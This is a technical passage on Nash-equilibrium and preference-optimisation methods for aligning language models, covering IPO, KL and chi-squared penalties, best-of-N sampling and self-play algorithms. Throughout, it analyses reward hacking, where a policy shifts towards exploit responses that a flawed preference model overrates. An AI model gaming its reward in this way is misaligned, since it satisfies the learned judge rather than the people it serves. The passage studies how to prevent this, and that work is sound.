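Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO becomes a way of playing the game if the compared responses come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. The policy then trains on the kinds of response it now produces. This helps because a policy trained on fixed data can achieve a low loss while drifting towards bad responses that the data never covered. In their version, however, the same trained preference model labels all the new pairs. Asking people to label them would add new information, but developers can also collect new human labels when they use a reward model.

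### An exploit that both players favour

The main objection to the game as a defence is that the opponent searches for weaknesses in the policy, not in the preference model. It gains by producing responses that the preference model prefers to the policy's, whether or not those preferences are correct. If the preference model overrates H, both players have an incentive to produce H.

Under a Bradley-Terry model, the game and the reward agree, as noted earlier. This holds even if the learned scores are wrong, and the proof is short. Let y* be the response with the highest learned score. Against any response y, its chance of winning is

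P(y* ≻ y) = σ(r(y*) − r(y)) ≥ 1/2

because the difference in scores is never negative. A policy that always gives y* therefore wins at least half the time against every rival, which makes it a Nash policy. Now take any policy π that sometimes gives a response with a lower score. Its win rate against "always y*" is

P(π ≻ y*) = Σ π(y) · σ(r(y) − r(y*)) < 1/2

Every σ term in this sum is at most 1/2, and at least one with positive weight is below 1/2. So π loses to y* and can't be a Nash policy. The Nash policies are exactly those that give only top-scoring responses, and these are the same policies that maximise the average reward. Without a KL penalty, playing the game with a Bradley-Terry model leads to the same exploit as maximising that model's reward.

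The same thing can happen with a general preference model. If the model gives H a 60% chance of beating each of G and M, any policy that sometimes gives G or M loses to "always H", so the only Nash policy always gives H. A 51% chance would have the same effect, so the upper limit on win rates doesn't prevent this.

The win rate during training wouldn't show the problem either, because a policy playing against itself wins half its comparisons whether it gives good answers or hacks the reward.

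A game can search for a judge's errors if its payoff is designed for that. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) contrasts its approach with Nash methods, which compute an equilibrium under a fixed preference model. Its method trains several preference models and uses their disagreement as the payoff. One player writes a response. The other sees it and writes a second response to make the models' predictions for the pair differ as much as possible. The first player tries to make this difficult. Developers can then ask people to label the pairs that cause the most disagreement.

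In small experiments that used a synthetic judge instead of people, training the players increased the share of pairs on which the models disagreed strongly with each other and, on average, predicted the wrong winner. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is an imperfect guide to errors, because all the models may make the same mistake.

### When one comparison is wrong

An error in a single pair can affect the two methods very differently. Suppose annotators choose G over M 80% of the time and M over H 90%, but H over G 60%. Perhaps H cites an invented source, which annotators notice when comparing H with M but not with G. A preference model with plenty of data learns all three probabilities accurately, including the mistaken preference for H over G.

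They form a cycle, so the Nash policy must mix the responses to avoid losing to any of them. To tie with G, its gains from playing H must cancel its losses from playing M, and to tie with M, its gains from playing G must cancel its losses from playing H:

0.1 · π(H) = 0.3 · π(M)

0.3 · π(G) = 0.4 · π(H)

The equilibrium is 50% G, 12.5% M and 37.5% H. The exploit, H, appears in more than a third of the answers because the equilibrium doesn't depend on whether the cycle comes from an exploit or from real differences between groups of people.

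A Bradley-Terry model can't represent the cycle, which helps here. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, G wins 60% of its comparisons, M wins 55% and H wins 35%. The fitted scores rank them in the same order, so the reward maximiser always gives G. H scores lowest because its heavy loss to M outweighs its narrow win over G.

The result reverses if the data contain almost no comparisons between M and H. Annotators prefer H to G by odds of 3 to 2 and G to M by odds of 4 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds and predicts that H beats M by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, when H would actually lose 90% of those comparisons. H then has the highest score, so the reward maximiser always gives H. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, the reversal happens when M–H comparisons make up less than 1 in 13, or about 8%, of the data.

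With a single score, comparisons of one pair affect predictions about other pairs, which can spread errors as well as correct them. If the G–H comparisons had been missing instead, the Bradley-Terry model would have predicted from the other two pairs that G beats H 97% of the time, while a preference model's prediction would have been a guess.

The table adds the earlier case in which H beats both G and M 60% of the time, and G again beats M 80% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, G and H each win 60% of their comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same score, but the game always selects H.

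| Annotators' mistakes | Comparisons in the data | Nash policy | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| H beats G and M, 60% each | equal numbers | always H | tie between G and H |
| H beats G only, 60% | equal numbers | 50% G, 12.5% M, 37.5% H | always G |
| H beats G only, 60% | under 8% M–H | 50% G, 12.5% M, 37.5% H | always H |

The last row assumes that the preference model learned the M–H pair correctly from a few comparisons. If the model wrongly predicted that H beats M, H would beat both alternatives and the Nash policy would always output H.

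The safer method therefore depends on where the errors are and which comparisons the data contain. The game has an advantage when the preference model is accurate on the pairs that expose an exploit and a reward model would obscure those pairs by averaging, while reward maximisation has an advantage when a mistake about one pair conflicts with many accurate comparisons elsewhere. Developers usually can't tell in advance which case applies.

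### Best-of-N and the win rate

Reward hacking can also persist in the simplest method of raising a win rate, the best-of-N sampling that Gao and colleagues used. Earlier theoretical work showed that it is inferior to more complicated methods when the goal is a high average reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead study the goal of a high win rate against the starting model. They measure the learned score's error by how often it ranks two responses from that model in the wrong order.

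With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is provably as good, up to a logarithmic factor, as any method that only samples responses from the starting model and scores them. The bounded payoff helps explain this result, because a very rare response with an enormous reward can greatly change the average reward but can hardly change the win rate. The proofs assume that a true reward determines which response should win, so they don't cover cyclic preferences.

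Even so, the method remains open to reward hacking. One part of Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss shrinks as N grows, because more samples make it easier to find a good response. But another part grows roughly as N times the error rate, because more samples also make it easier to find a response that the learned score overrates.

For example, suppose one response in a thousand is an exploit. The learned score puts exploits above everything else, although they are really the worst responses, and ranks all the others correctly. It then picks the right winner in 99.8% of random pairs. These are best-of-N's win rates against the starting model:

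| N | According to the learned score | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 31 | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% |

The true win rate peaks at about N = 31 and then falls sharply, while the learned win rate keeps rising. At N = 1,000, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one exploit, and best-of-N always picks an exploit when there is one.

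Sriraman and Block propose a variant that doesn't deteriorate as N grows. It returns a random response from the top 1/M of the sample, where the developer chooses M separately from N. With M = 30 in this example, about 3% of the answers are exploits and the true win rate settles near 95% as N grows. At M = 1,000, however, the top group would consist almost entirely of exploits. The variant works by limiting how much more often the policy can give any response than the starting model does. A win-rate objective alone doesn't impose that limit.

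## What does the KL penalty add to the min-max objective?

The KL penalty limits how much more often the policy can give a response than the starting model does. How much this reduces reward hacking depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the preference model is more likely to be wrong when the policy is further from the starting model.

### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues replace the win rate with

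P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)

The first player maximizes this number and the second minimizes it. The KL terms therefore need opposite signs to penalize both players for moving away from μ, as *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) points out. If both terms had a minus sign, the second player would gain by moving away.

The game is still symmetric, because P_τ(π ≻ π′) and P_τ(π′ ≻ π) sum to 1. A policy playing against itself gets 1/2, so the value of the game is still 1/2. But the payoff is no longer a probability and can be below 0 or above 1.

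Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. If the reference policy wrote the responses that annotators compared, the preference model is probably most accurate on similar responses. Developers may also want to keep the trained policy close to one they already know is safe.

### The equilibrium condition

Suppose the opponent π′ is fixed. The first player can't change the opponent's penalty, so it faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward for a response y is P(y ≻ π′), its win rate against the opponent. The solution has the same form as before, with probabilities proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). In equilibrium both players use the same policy, so this policy must be the best response to itself:

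π(y) = μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Because π appears on both sides, the condition doesn't give π directly, so algorithms such as Nash-MD have to approach it step by step.

With only two responses, the penalized game can be solved by hand. Against any policy, the win rate of y₁ exceeds that of y₂ by P(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2. If 51% of people prefer y₁ and μ gives both equally often, the equilibrium gives y₁ with probability σ(0.01/τ), which is 52.5% at τ = 0.1 and 78% at τ = 0.008. The penalty therefore replaces the original game's sudden switch between responses at 50% support with a gradual change.

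It also leaves only one equilibrium. The original game can have many. If two responses tie with each other and beat everything else, for example, any mixture of the two is a Nash policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) has a short proof that the penalty rules this out. Let v be a policy that satisfies the equilibrium condition. Substituting the condition into the payoff gives, for any rival π,

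P_τ(π ≻ v) = 1/2 − τ KL(π ‖ v)

Suppose w is also a Nash policy. The payoff of w against v is 1/2 − τ KL(w ‖ v), and the payoff of v against w is 1/2 − τ KL(v ‖ w). The two payoffs must sum to 1, so both divergences are zero, and w and v are the same policy.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies this solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in such an equilibrium choose better options more often, but they don't always choose the best one. The smaller τ is, the closer they come to a strict best response.

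### How much more likely a response can become

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) lies between 1 and exp(1/τ). Z is the average of this quantity over responses from μ, so it is at least 1. It follows that

π(y) / μ(y) ≤ exp(1/τ)

At τ = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times can reach a probability of at most about 2%. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 for their summarisation experiments, after trying four values from 0.005 to 0.02. At that value the limit is about 10⁵⁴, which is too high to have any practical effect.

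The limit describes the worst case, and the penalty can do more than it suggests. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million under μ, the preference model gives it the same chance q of beating every other response, and all the others tie. The equilibrium condition then multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp((q − 1/2)/τ). The table shows how often the equilibrium policy gives the exploit:

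| Exploit's chance of beating any other response | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 21% |
| 75% | 0.001% | 21% | over 99.99% |
| 100% | 0.015% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At τ = 0.008, the penalty still suppresses an exploit that the preference model slightly favours, but not one that it strongly favours. A real training run may stop well before it reaches these equilibria, however. Munos and colleagues, for instance, trained for 10,000 steps. If an exploit stays rare in such a run, stopping early may be a bigger reason than the penalty.

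### Comparison with a penalised reward

In ordinary RLHF, the best policy is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where β is the penalty weight. If the reward has no upper limit, it can multiply the odds of one response relative to another by any amount. At β = 1, a 20-point advantage in reward multiplies those odds by about 485 million, and another 20 points would multiply them by the same factor again. Developers can get a limit like the game's by restricting rewards to between 0 and R, which caps the factor at exp(R/β).

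β and τ aren't directly comparable, because β converts KL divergence into reward points and τ converts it into win probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.1 reward points raises the chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. For responses with similar scores, a given β therefore has about the same effect as τ = β/4. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their RLHF baseline, which corresponds to τ = 0.0125. By this measure, the game's penalty was only slightly weaker than the baseline's, even though its τ was about one-sixth of the baseline's β.

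The game's limit comes from its bounded payoff, and IPO has the same limit for the same reason. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) study games with other payoffs. If the payoff is the difference between two scores, r(y) − r(y′), the regularised game has exactly the same solution as RLHF and adds no limit of its own.

### Why distance from the reference policy is a crude guard

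The equilibrium condition depends on the preference model's predictions and on μ, but not on how much evidence supports each prediction. If two responses are equally rare under μ and have the same predicted win rate, the policy gives them the same probability, even if annotators judged one of them a thousand times and never saw the other. Such uneven coverage can easily occur when developers reuse comparisons of responses from other models.

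Even if all the data come from μ, KL divergence is a poor measure of the risk. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study the case of a learned reward, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that true rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model's score differences on pairs of responses from μ. The average error on responses from another policy π is the average over μ of the error multiplied by π(y)/μ(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

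ε · √(1 + 2χ²(π ‖ μ)), where χ²(π ‖ μ) = ½ E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y) − 1)²]

The chi-squared divergence χ² averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, whereas KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. A large increase in the probability of a rare response therefore raises χ² far more than KL.

Suppose one policy gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like μ. Another shifts the balance between two common types of answer from 50–50 to 70–30. Both have a KL divergence of 0.082 from μ, so the KL penalty is the same for both. But χ² is about 50 for the policy with the rare response and 0.08 for the other, so the bound on the average error is ten times ε for the first policy and 1.08 times ε for the second. If annotators compared 100,000 pairs of responses from μ to this prompt, they would probably never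 see the rare response but would see both common types many times.

### Replacing KL with χ²

Huang and colleagues therefore add a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, with the same weight β for both. They keep the KL term because χ² alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which would break the derivation that turns RLHF into DPO. With both terms, DPO needs only one change. Wherever its loss contains log(π(y)/μ(y)), their method, χPO, uses

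π(y)/μ(y) + log(π(y)/μ(y))

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times more likely. With R/β = 10, that is a factor of 11, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. In the preference game, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 0.008 the limit is 126, so an exploit that starts with a one-in-a-million probability can reach at most about 0.013%.

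An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference this makes. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 1/2, half the time. It also has two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner isn't told which is which. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the reward model may swap their values. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 96% of the time, while χPO with the same β gives it about 0.5% of the time. Raising β makes DPO safer here, but Huang and colleagues show that it then learns too little from correct rewards.

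The general guarantee for χPO is that it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't matter, whereas DPO's performance can depend on the worst-covered policy it might choose. The guarantee requires that the model can represent the best policy under the combined penalty, and the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the true rewards.

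Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates against a fixed baseline after one and four passes through the data:

| Penalty weight | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| β = 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| β = 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| β = 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

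With the standard settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO is much more robust to a weak penalty or long training, though it also declined over four passes at β = 0.05. Part of its advantage comes from having a stronger overall penalty at the same β.

### A harder problem for the game

The guarantee that χPO competes with any well-covered policy relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer an equivalent guarantee for general preferences. They construct two sets of preferences, each with a Nash policy that the data cover well. Every learning method, however many comparisons it has, fails on at least one of the two sets, where some other policy beats the learned one at least 53% of the time on average.

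A Nash policy has to do well against every rival, so data about its own responses aren't enough if a rival can use a response that annotators have never compared with them. If each response had a single score, comparisons between the rival's response and others would still help estimate its score.

Huang and colleagues also develop a version of χPO for the game, which fits a preference model and then trains by self-play with the combined penalty. They prove that it comes close to the equilibrium if the data cover a strong reply to any policy. This condition is weaker than covering every policy but stronger than covering only the Nash policy.

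### One unlucky comparison

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a χ² penalty can also fail if the data don't come from the reference policy. In its example, there are three responses, A, B and C, and the true scores of A and C are 1 and 0. Each of the N comparisons has a 1/N chance of being between A and C, and the rest are between A and B. There is at least a 37% chance that A and C are compared exactly once, and C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. So there is at least a 10% chance that C's only comparison is one it won by luck.

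When this happens, the outcome depends on B and on the reference policy:

- If B is as good as A and the reference policy is already the best one available, DPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) raise the probability of C from 16% to 33%. The average true score falls from 0.84 to 0.67.
- If B is as bad as C and the reference policy gives all three equally often, DPO and IPO reach an average score of 0.42, when 0.58 was possible.

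In the latter case, IPO still improves on the reference policy's score of 0.33, so the lucky win only prevents a further gain. χPO does worse than the reference policy, even though it stays close to it. The KL divergence is only about 0.1 and C becomes only about twice as likely, so a limit on how far probabilities can rise would have to be extremely strict to prevent this.

The proof assumes Bradley-Terry is correct and considers only policies that make one response at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. It even gives the learner the right settings for A and B, so only C must be learned. Rashidinejad and Tian explain that their result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, which assumes the data come from the reference policy. In the example where χPO does damage, such data would compare C with A or B about a quarter of the time, and one lucky win would hardly matter. But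 developers often train on comparisons of other models' responses.

Experiments with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters fit this explanation. Rashidinejad and Tian measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. In two settings with existing preference datasets, χPO scored 11.1% and 13.2%, while DPO scored 18.5% and 22.5%. In two settings where the starting model wrote the compared responses, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3%, about the same as DPO's 40.9% and 44.2%. However, the settings with existing datasets also began with much weaker models, and a strong penalty may have done worse there simply because those models had more to learn.

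### What the penalty costs

The KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from the one that preferences alone would give and towards the reference policy μ. Suppose μ gives y₁ 90% of the time and y₂ 10% of the time, but 70% of people prefer y₂. Without a penalty, the Nash policy always gives y₂. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, it gives y₂ only 45% of the time, and a policy that always gives y₂ beats it in 61% of comparisons. The equilibrium therefore depends on how often μ gives each response, even if the preference model is perfect.

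Rearranging the equilibrium payoff shows how much of the original guarantee survives. For the regularised Nash policy π and any rival π′,

P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π ‖ μ) − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)

The policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference policy μ, and more than half if it differs from μ. But a rival far from μ may beat it. If the rival always gives a response that μ gives one time in a million, its KL divergence from μ is 13.8. At τ = 0.008 the rival can win at most 61% of the time, but at τ = 0.1 the formula gives no guarantee.

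*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) shows that, with the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy μ. A harmful response that μ sometimes gives can therefore become very rare but never impossible, and a good response that μ never gives can't appear.

The penalty also treats an exploit and a real improvement the same way. If people would always prefer an answer that μ gives only one time in a million, the earlier table applies to that answer too. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy would give it 0.015% of the time. At τ = 0.008, the policy would almost always give it, but would do the same with an exploit that the preference model rated just as highly.

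## How is the equilibrium computed for a language model?

We found the Nash policy for three responses with a few lines of algebra, but a language model has far too many possible responses for that. The usual methods instead approach the equilibrium in small steps. At each step, they sample responses from the current policy, compare them, and make the winners more likely. The methods differ mainly in which opponent they use and how they keep each step small.

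### One model for both players

Because the game is symmetric, developers can train one model against itself, which avoids the extra memory and instability of training two. Swamy and colleagues show that this gives the same result as training two copies with the same update rule. The copies start out identical, face identical opponents and receive the same payoffs, so they take the same first step. They are then still identical, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

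Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several responses from the policy and rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. For example, a response with a 70%, 60% and 50% chance of beating three others gets a reward of 0.6. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy to increase this reward. As the policy improves, the same response is compared with better ones, so its reward falls.

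In their robot experiments, Swamy and colleagues compared each new attempt with a queue of recent ones. This doesn't work for language models because answers to different prompts aren't comparable, so developers have to sample several responses to every prompt. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten comparisons, while scoring them with a reward model takes five evaluations.

For a language model, the exact version of the SPO update is

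π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Here t counts the rounds, η is the learning rate, and P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy. With η = 1, if one response wins 80% of the time and another wins 50%, a single update multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by 1.35. This rule, called Hedge or multiplicative weights, is a no-regret rule, which means that its regret R(T) grows more slowly than T. Regret is the extra payoff that the best fixed policy would have earned over T rounds against the same opponents.

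This is enough to prove convergence. A policy playing itself always earns 1/2, so T rounds of self-play earn T/2. A fixed rival q would have earned T · P(q ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the average of the T policies. The difference is at most R(T), so

P(q ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + R(T)/T

No rival can beat the average policy by more than R(T)/T, which shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. With Hedge and a suitable learning rate, this bound shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate of 1/T when one policy clearly beats all the others.

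### Why the latest policy can circle the equilibrium

This guarantee covers only the average policy. The A, B, C cycle, a mild form of rock-paper-scissors, shows what can happen to the latest one. The table follows Hedge with η = 3 from a policy that answers A half the time:

| Round | A | B | C | Strongest rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 21.6% | 23.0% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
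| 16 | 19.7% | 61.8% | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| 24 | 68.5% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 58.6% |
| Average of rounds 0–23 | 32.9% | 35.7% | 31.4% | 50.7% |

C beats A, so the policy shifts towards C. Once C is common, B wins more often, so the policy shifts towards B and then back towards A. After 24 rounds, it favours A more strongly than at the start and is easier to beat. The average of the policies, however, gives A, B and C a probability of about one third each.

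The outward spiral would occur with other numbers too. The product of the three probabilities is highest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27. The three win rates always sum to 3/2, so the exponentials in the update multiply the product by exp(3η/2). Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one then divides the product by Z³, where Z is their sum before rescaling. The policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so Z is at least exp(η/2) by Jensen's inequality. The product therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the policy isn't at the equilibrium. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

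To deploy the average policy, developers would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 24 versions would need 384 gigabytes. Averaging the parameters instead would give a different policy, because a network's output doesn't depend linearly on its parameters. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls deploying such a mixture unrealistic. Much of the later work therefore aims for last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

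### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues achieve this for the KL-regularised game with an algorithm called Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps while penalising its distance from a starting point. Each round first mixes the current policy with the reference policy μ:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. With ητ = 1/4, a response that has a probability of 10% under the current policy and 0.1% under μ gets a weight of 3.2% before rescaling. The mixture then serves as both the starting point of the step and the opponent:

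π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ))

Let π* be the Nash policy of the regularised game. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance from π*, and the second allows for the error of taking a step of finite size. A constant η would leave some of this error in place forever, so the learning rate has to fall. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the result is

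KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound applies to the final policy. It depends heavily on the penalty weight τ, but not on the number of possible responses or how rare they are. It guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds at τ = 0.1, and after about 1.25 million at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments.

The KL penalty can stop the circling even without a mixed opponent. Suppose the A, B, C policy plays itself with η = 3, but each step starts from a mixture of the current policy and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability. Near the equilibrium, τ = 0.1 cuts the policy's distance from it by about 24% a round. With τ = 0.008, the distance grows by about 2% a round, and η would have to be below about 1.7 to stop the policy spiralling outwards.

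### The policy-gradient version

Developers can't apply these updates exactly to a neural network. Nash-MD-PG, the practical version, samples one response y from the current policy π_θ and another, y′, from a geometric mixture that gives μ a weight of β. A preference model compares them. The algorithm then moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

∇ log π_θ(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x))]

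The gradient in front points towards making y more likely, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. If y has a 70% chance of winning and is twice as likely as under μ, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.0055 ≈ 0.19 at τ = 0.008, so y becomes more likely. Subtracting 1/2 makes the steps less noisy without changing their average.

At β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, so training is plain self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy μ, so the policy learns a best response to μ. Munos and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 1 and got their best results between 0.125 and 0.375.

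In the theorem, the weight on μ is ητ = 2/(t + 2), which shrinks towards zero, so the opponent gradually becomes the current policy. This version keeps β fixed. If training converges with β between 0 and 1, the final policy is a best response to a mixture of itself and μ, and generally isn't the Nash policy. The algorithm also takes one gradient step per round, whereas the theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best policy.

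The mixture is only approximate, because a language model generates one token at a time. Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions for each token separately, which gives a different distribution from mixing the probabilities of whole responses. They leave measuring the size of this difference to future work.

A related algorithm, Nash-EMA, trains the model against an opponent whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the model's past parameters. It imitates fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Averaging parameters avoids storing many models, but it only approximates averaging policies, so Nash-EMA does not have the convergence guarantee.

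### Learning from pairs of responses

Several methods replace reinforcement learning with a simpler loss on pairs of responses, as DPO does. One is online IPO, which applies the IPO loss to pairs from the current policy. For a fixed source of responses ρ, the policy that minimises the IPO loss gives each response y a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ). When ρ is the policy itself, this is the equilibrium condition of the regularised game. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the average gradient of online IPO equals that of self-play. Their variant, IPO-MD, draws the responses from the Nash-MD mixture instead.

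Online DPO doesn't always settle on the game's equilibrium policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that when there are only two possible responses, it does so only if people prefer each response exactly half the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, combine the IPO idea with smaller steps. Their algorithm, INPO, aims in each round for

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

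The only difference from Nash-MD is that the opponent is the current policy. To reach this target, INPO draws pairs from π_t and minimises (h − η/2)², where y_w is the winner, y_l the loser, and

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − ητ log(μ(y_w)/μ(y_l)) − (1 − ητ) log(π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l))

If ητ = 1, the π_t term disappears and the loss reduces to the IPO loss. Smaller values of ητ keep each new policy closer to the last one. The loss needs only the winner of each comparison, not an estimate of each response's win rate. A response with a higher win rate wins more often, so the average over many pairs contains the same information.

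Zhang and colleagues prove a last-iterate bound for the exact updates:

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)), where C = max(Bτ, 1)

They assume that the absolute value of log(π(y)/μ(y)) never exceeds B. For exact updates that start from μ, B = 1/τ is enough, because each round multiplies the differences between these log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the differences never exceed 1/τ. This makes C equal to 1 and the bound four times that of Nash-MD. The result shows that last-iterate convergence doesn't require the mixed opponent, although Munos and colleagues didn't expect self-play to have it.

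Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the Hedge update without a fixed reference policy. Their algorithm, SPPO, samples K responses to each prompt, estimates each one's win rate P̂ against the rest, and minimises

(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))²

SPPO makes a response more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. The threshold of 1/2 replaces a normalising constant that would take a lot of computation to estimate. DPO and IPO control only the gap between the winning and losing responses, so both responses can become less likely as long as the loser's probability falls further. SPPO's convergence proof shows that the average policy over T iterations approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

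Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also aims for the Hedge update, but it fits the difference between two responses' win rates. The responses can come from another model, such as a stronger teacher. Rosset and colleagues note that each exact update beats the previous policy:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η

They call this monotonic improvement, but in the rock-paper-scissors example, every policy also beats the one before it, and after 24 rounds the latest policy is easier to beat than the first.

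DNO's practical version is close to DPO repeated in rounds. It samples several responses, adds one from GPT-4, ranks them, and applies the DPO loss to pairs in which one response is clearly better. Developers then keep the model from whichever round does best on validation data. Rosset and colleagues argue that this should approximate the exact algorithm, but their convergence guarantee covers only the exact one.

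### Moving the reference policy

Nash-MD and INPO converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which depends on the reference policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) aims for the equilibrium of the original game instead. Its algorithm, MPO, solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats.

In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer y₂, but μ gives it only 10% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the first regularised equilibrium gives y₂ 45% of the time. Making that policy the new reference raises this to 86%, and repeating the step raises it to 98%. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of regularised equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

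Within each regularised game, the error shrinks by a constant factor of 1 + ητ per step, which is called linear convergence. This is eventually faster than a 1/T rate, but the guaranteed rate is slow when τ is small because the proof limits η to τ/L², where L measures how quickly the payoffs change with the policy. If L = 1, halving the error takes about 70 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 10,800 at τ = 0.008.

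Moving the reference policy also weakens the penalty as a defence against reward hacking. Consider the earlier exploit, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing under μ and a 75% chance of beating any other response. With μ fixed and τ = 0.1, the solution produces it only 0.001% of the time. If each solution becomes the next reference, the sixth solution produces it 77% of the time. SPPO and DNO have the same weakness, because they limit how far each round moves from the previous policy but not the total departure from μ.

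Wang and colleagues say it can be hard in practice to tell when a policy has reached the equilibrium, so they replace both the reference policy and the opponent after a fixed number of steps.

### Looking one step ahead

Plain self-play circles because each step responds to an opponent that is about to change. Extragradient methods first take a trial step and then use the trial policy as the opponent for the real one:

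π̃(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̃))

In the A, B, C example with η = 3, a plain step near the equilibrium increases the distance from it by about 4%, while an extragradient step reduces it by about 4%. Extragradient updates don't require a KL penalty, but each one takes two rounds of sampling and comparison.

Proximal-point methods use the new policy itself as the opponent. π_{t+1} therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and these methods find it by repeated approximation. In the example, this also reduces the distance by about 4% per step. Optimistic methods avoid the second round of comparisons by using the previous round's payoffs to predict the next ones.

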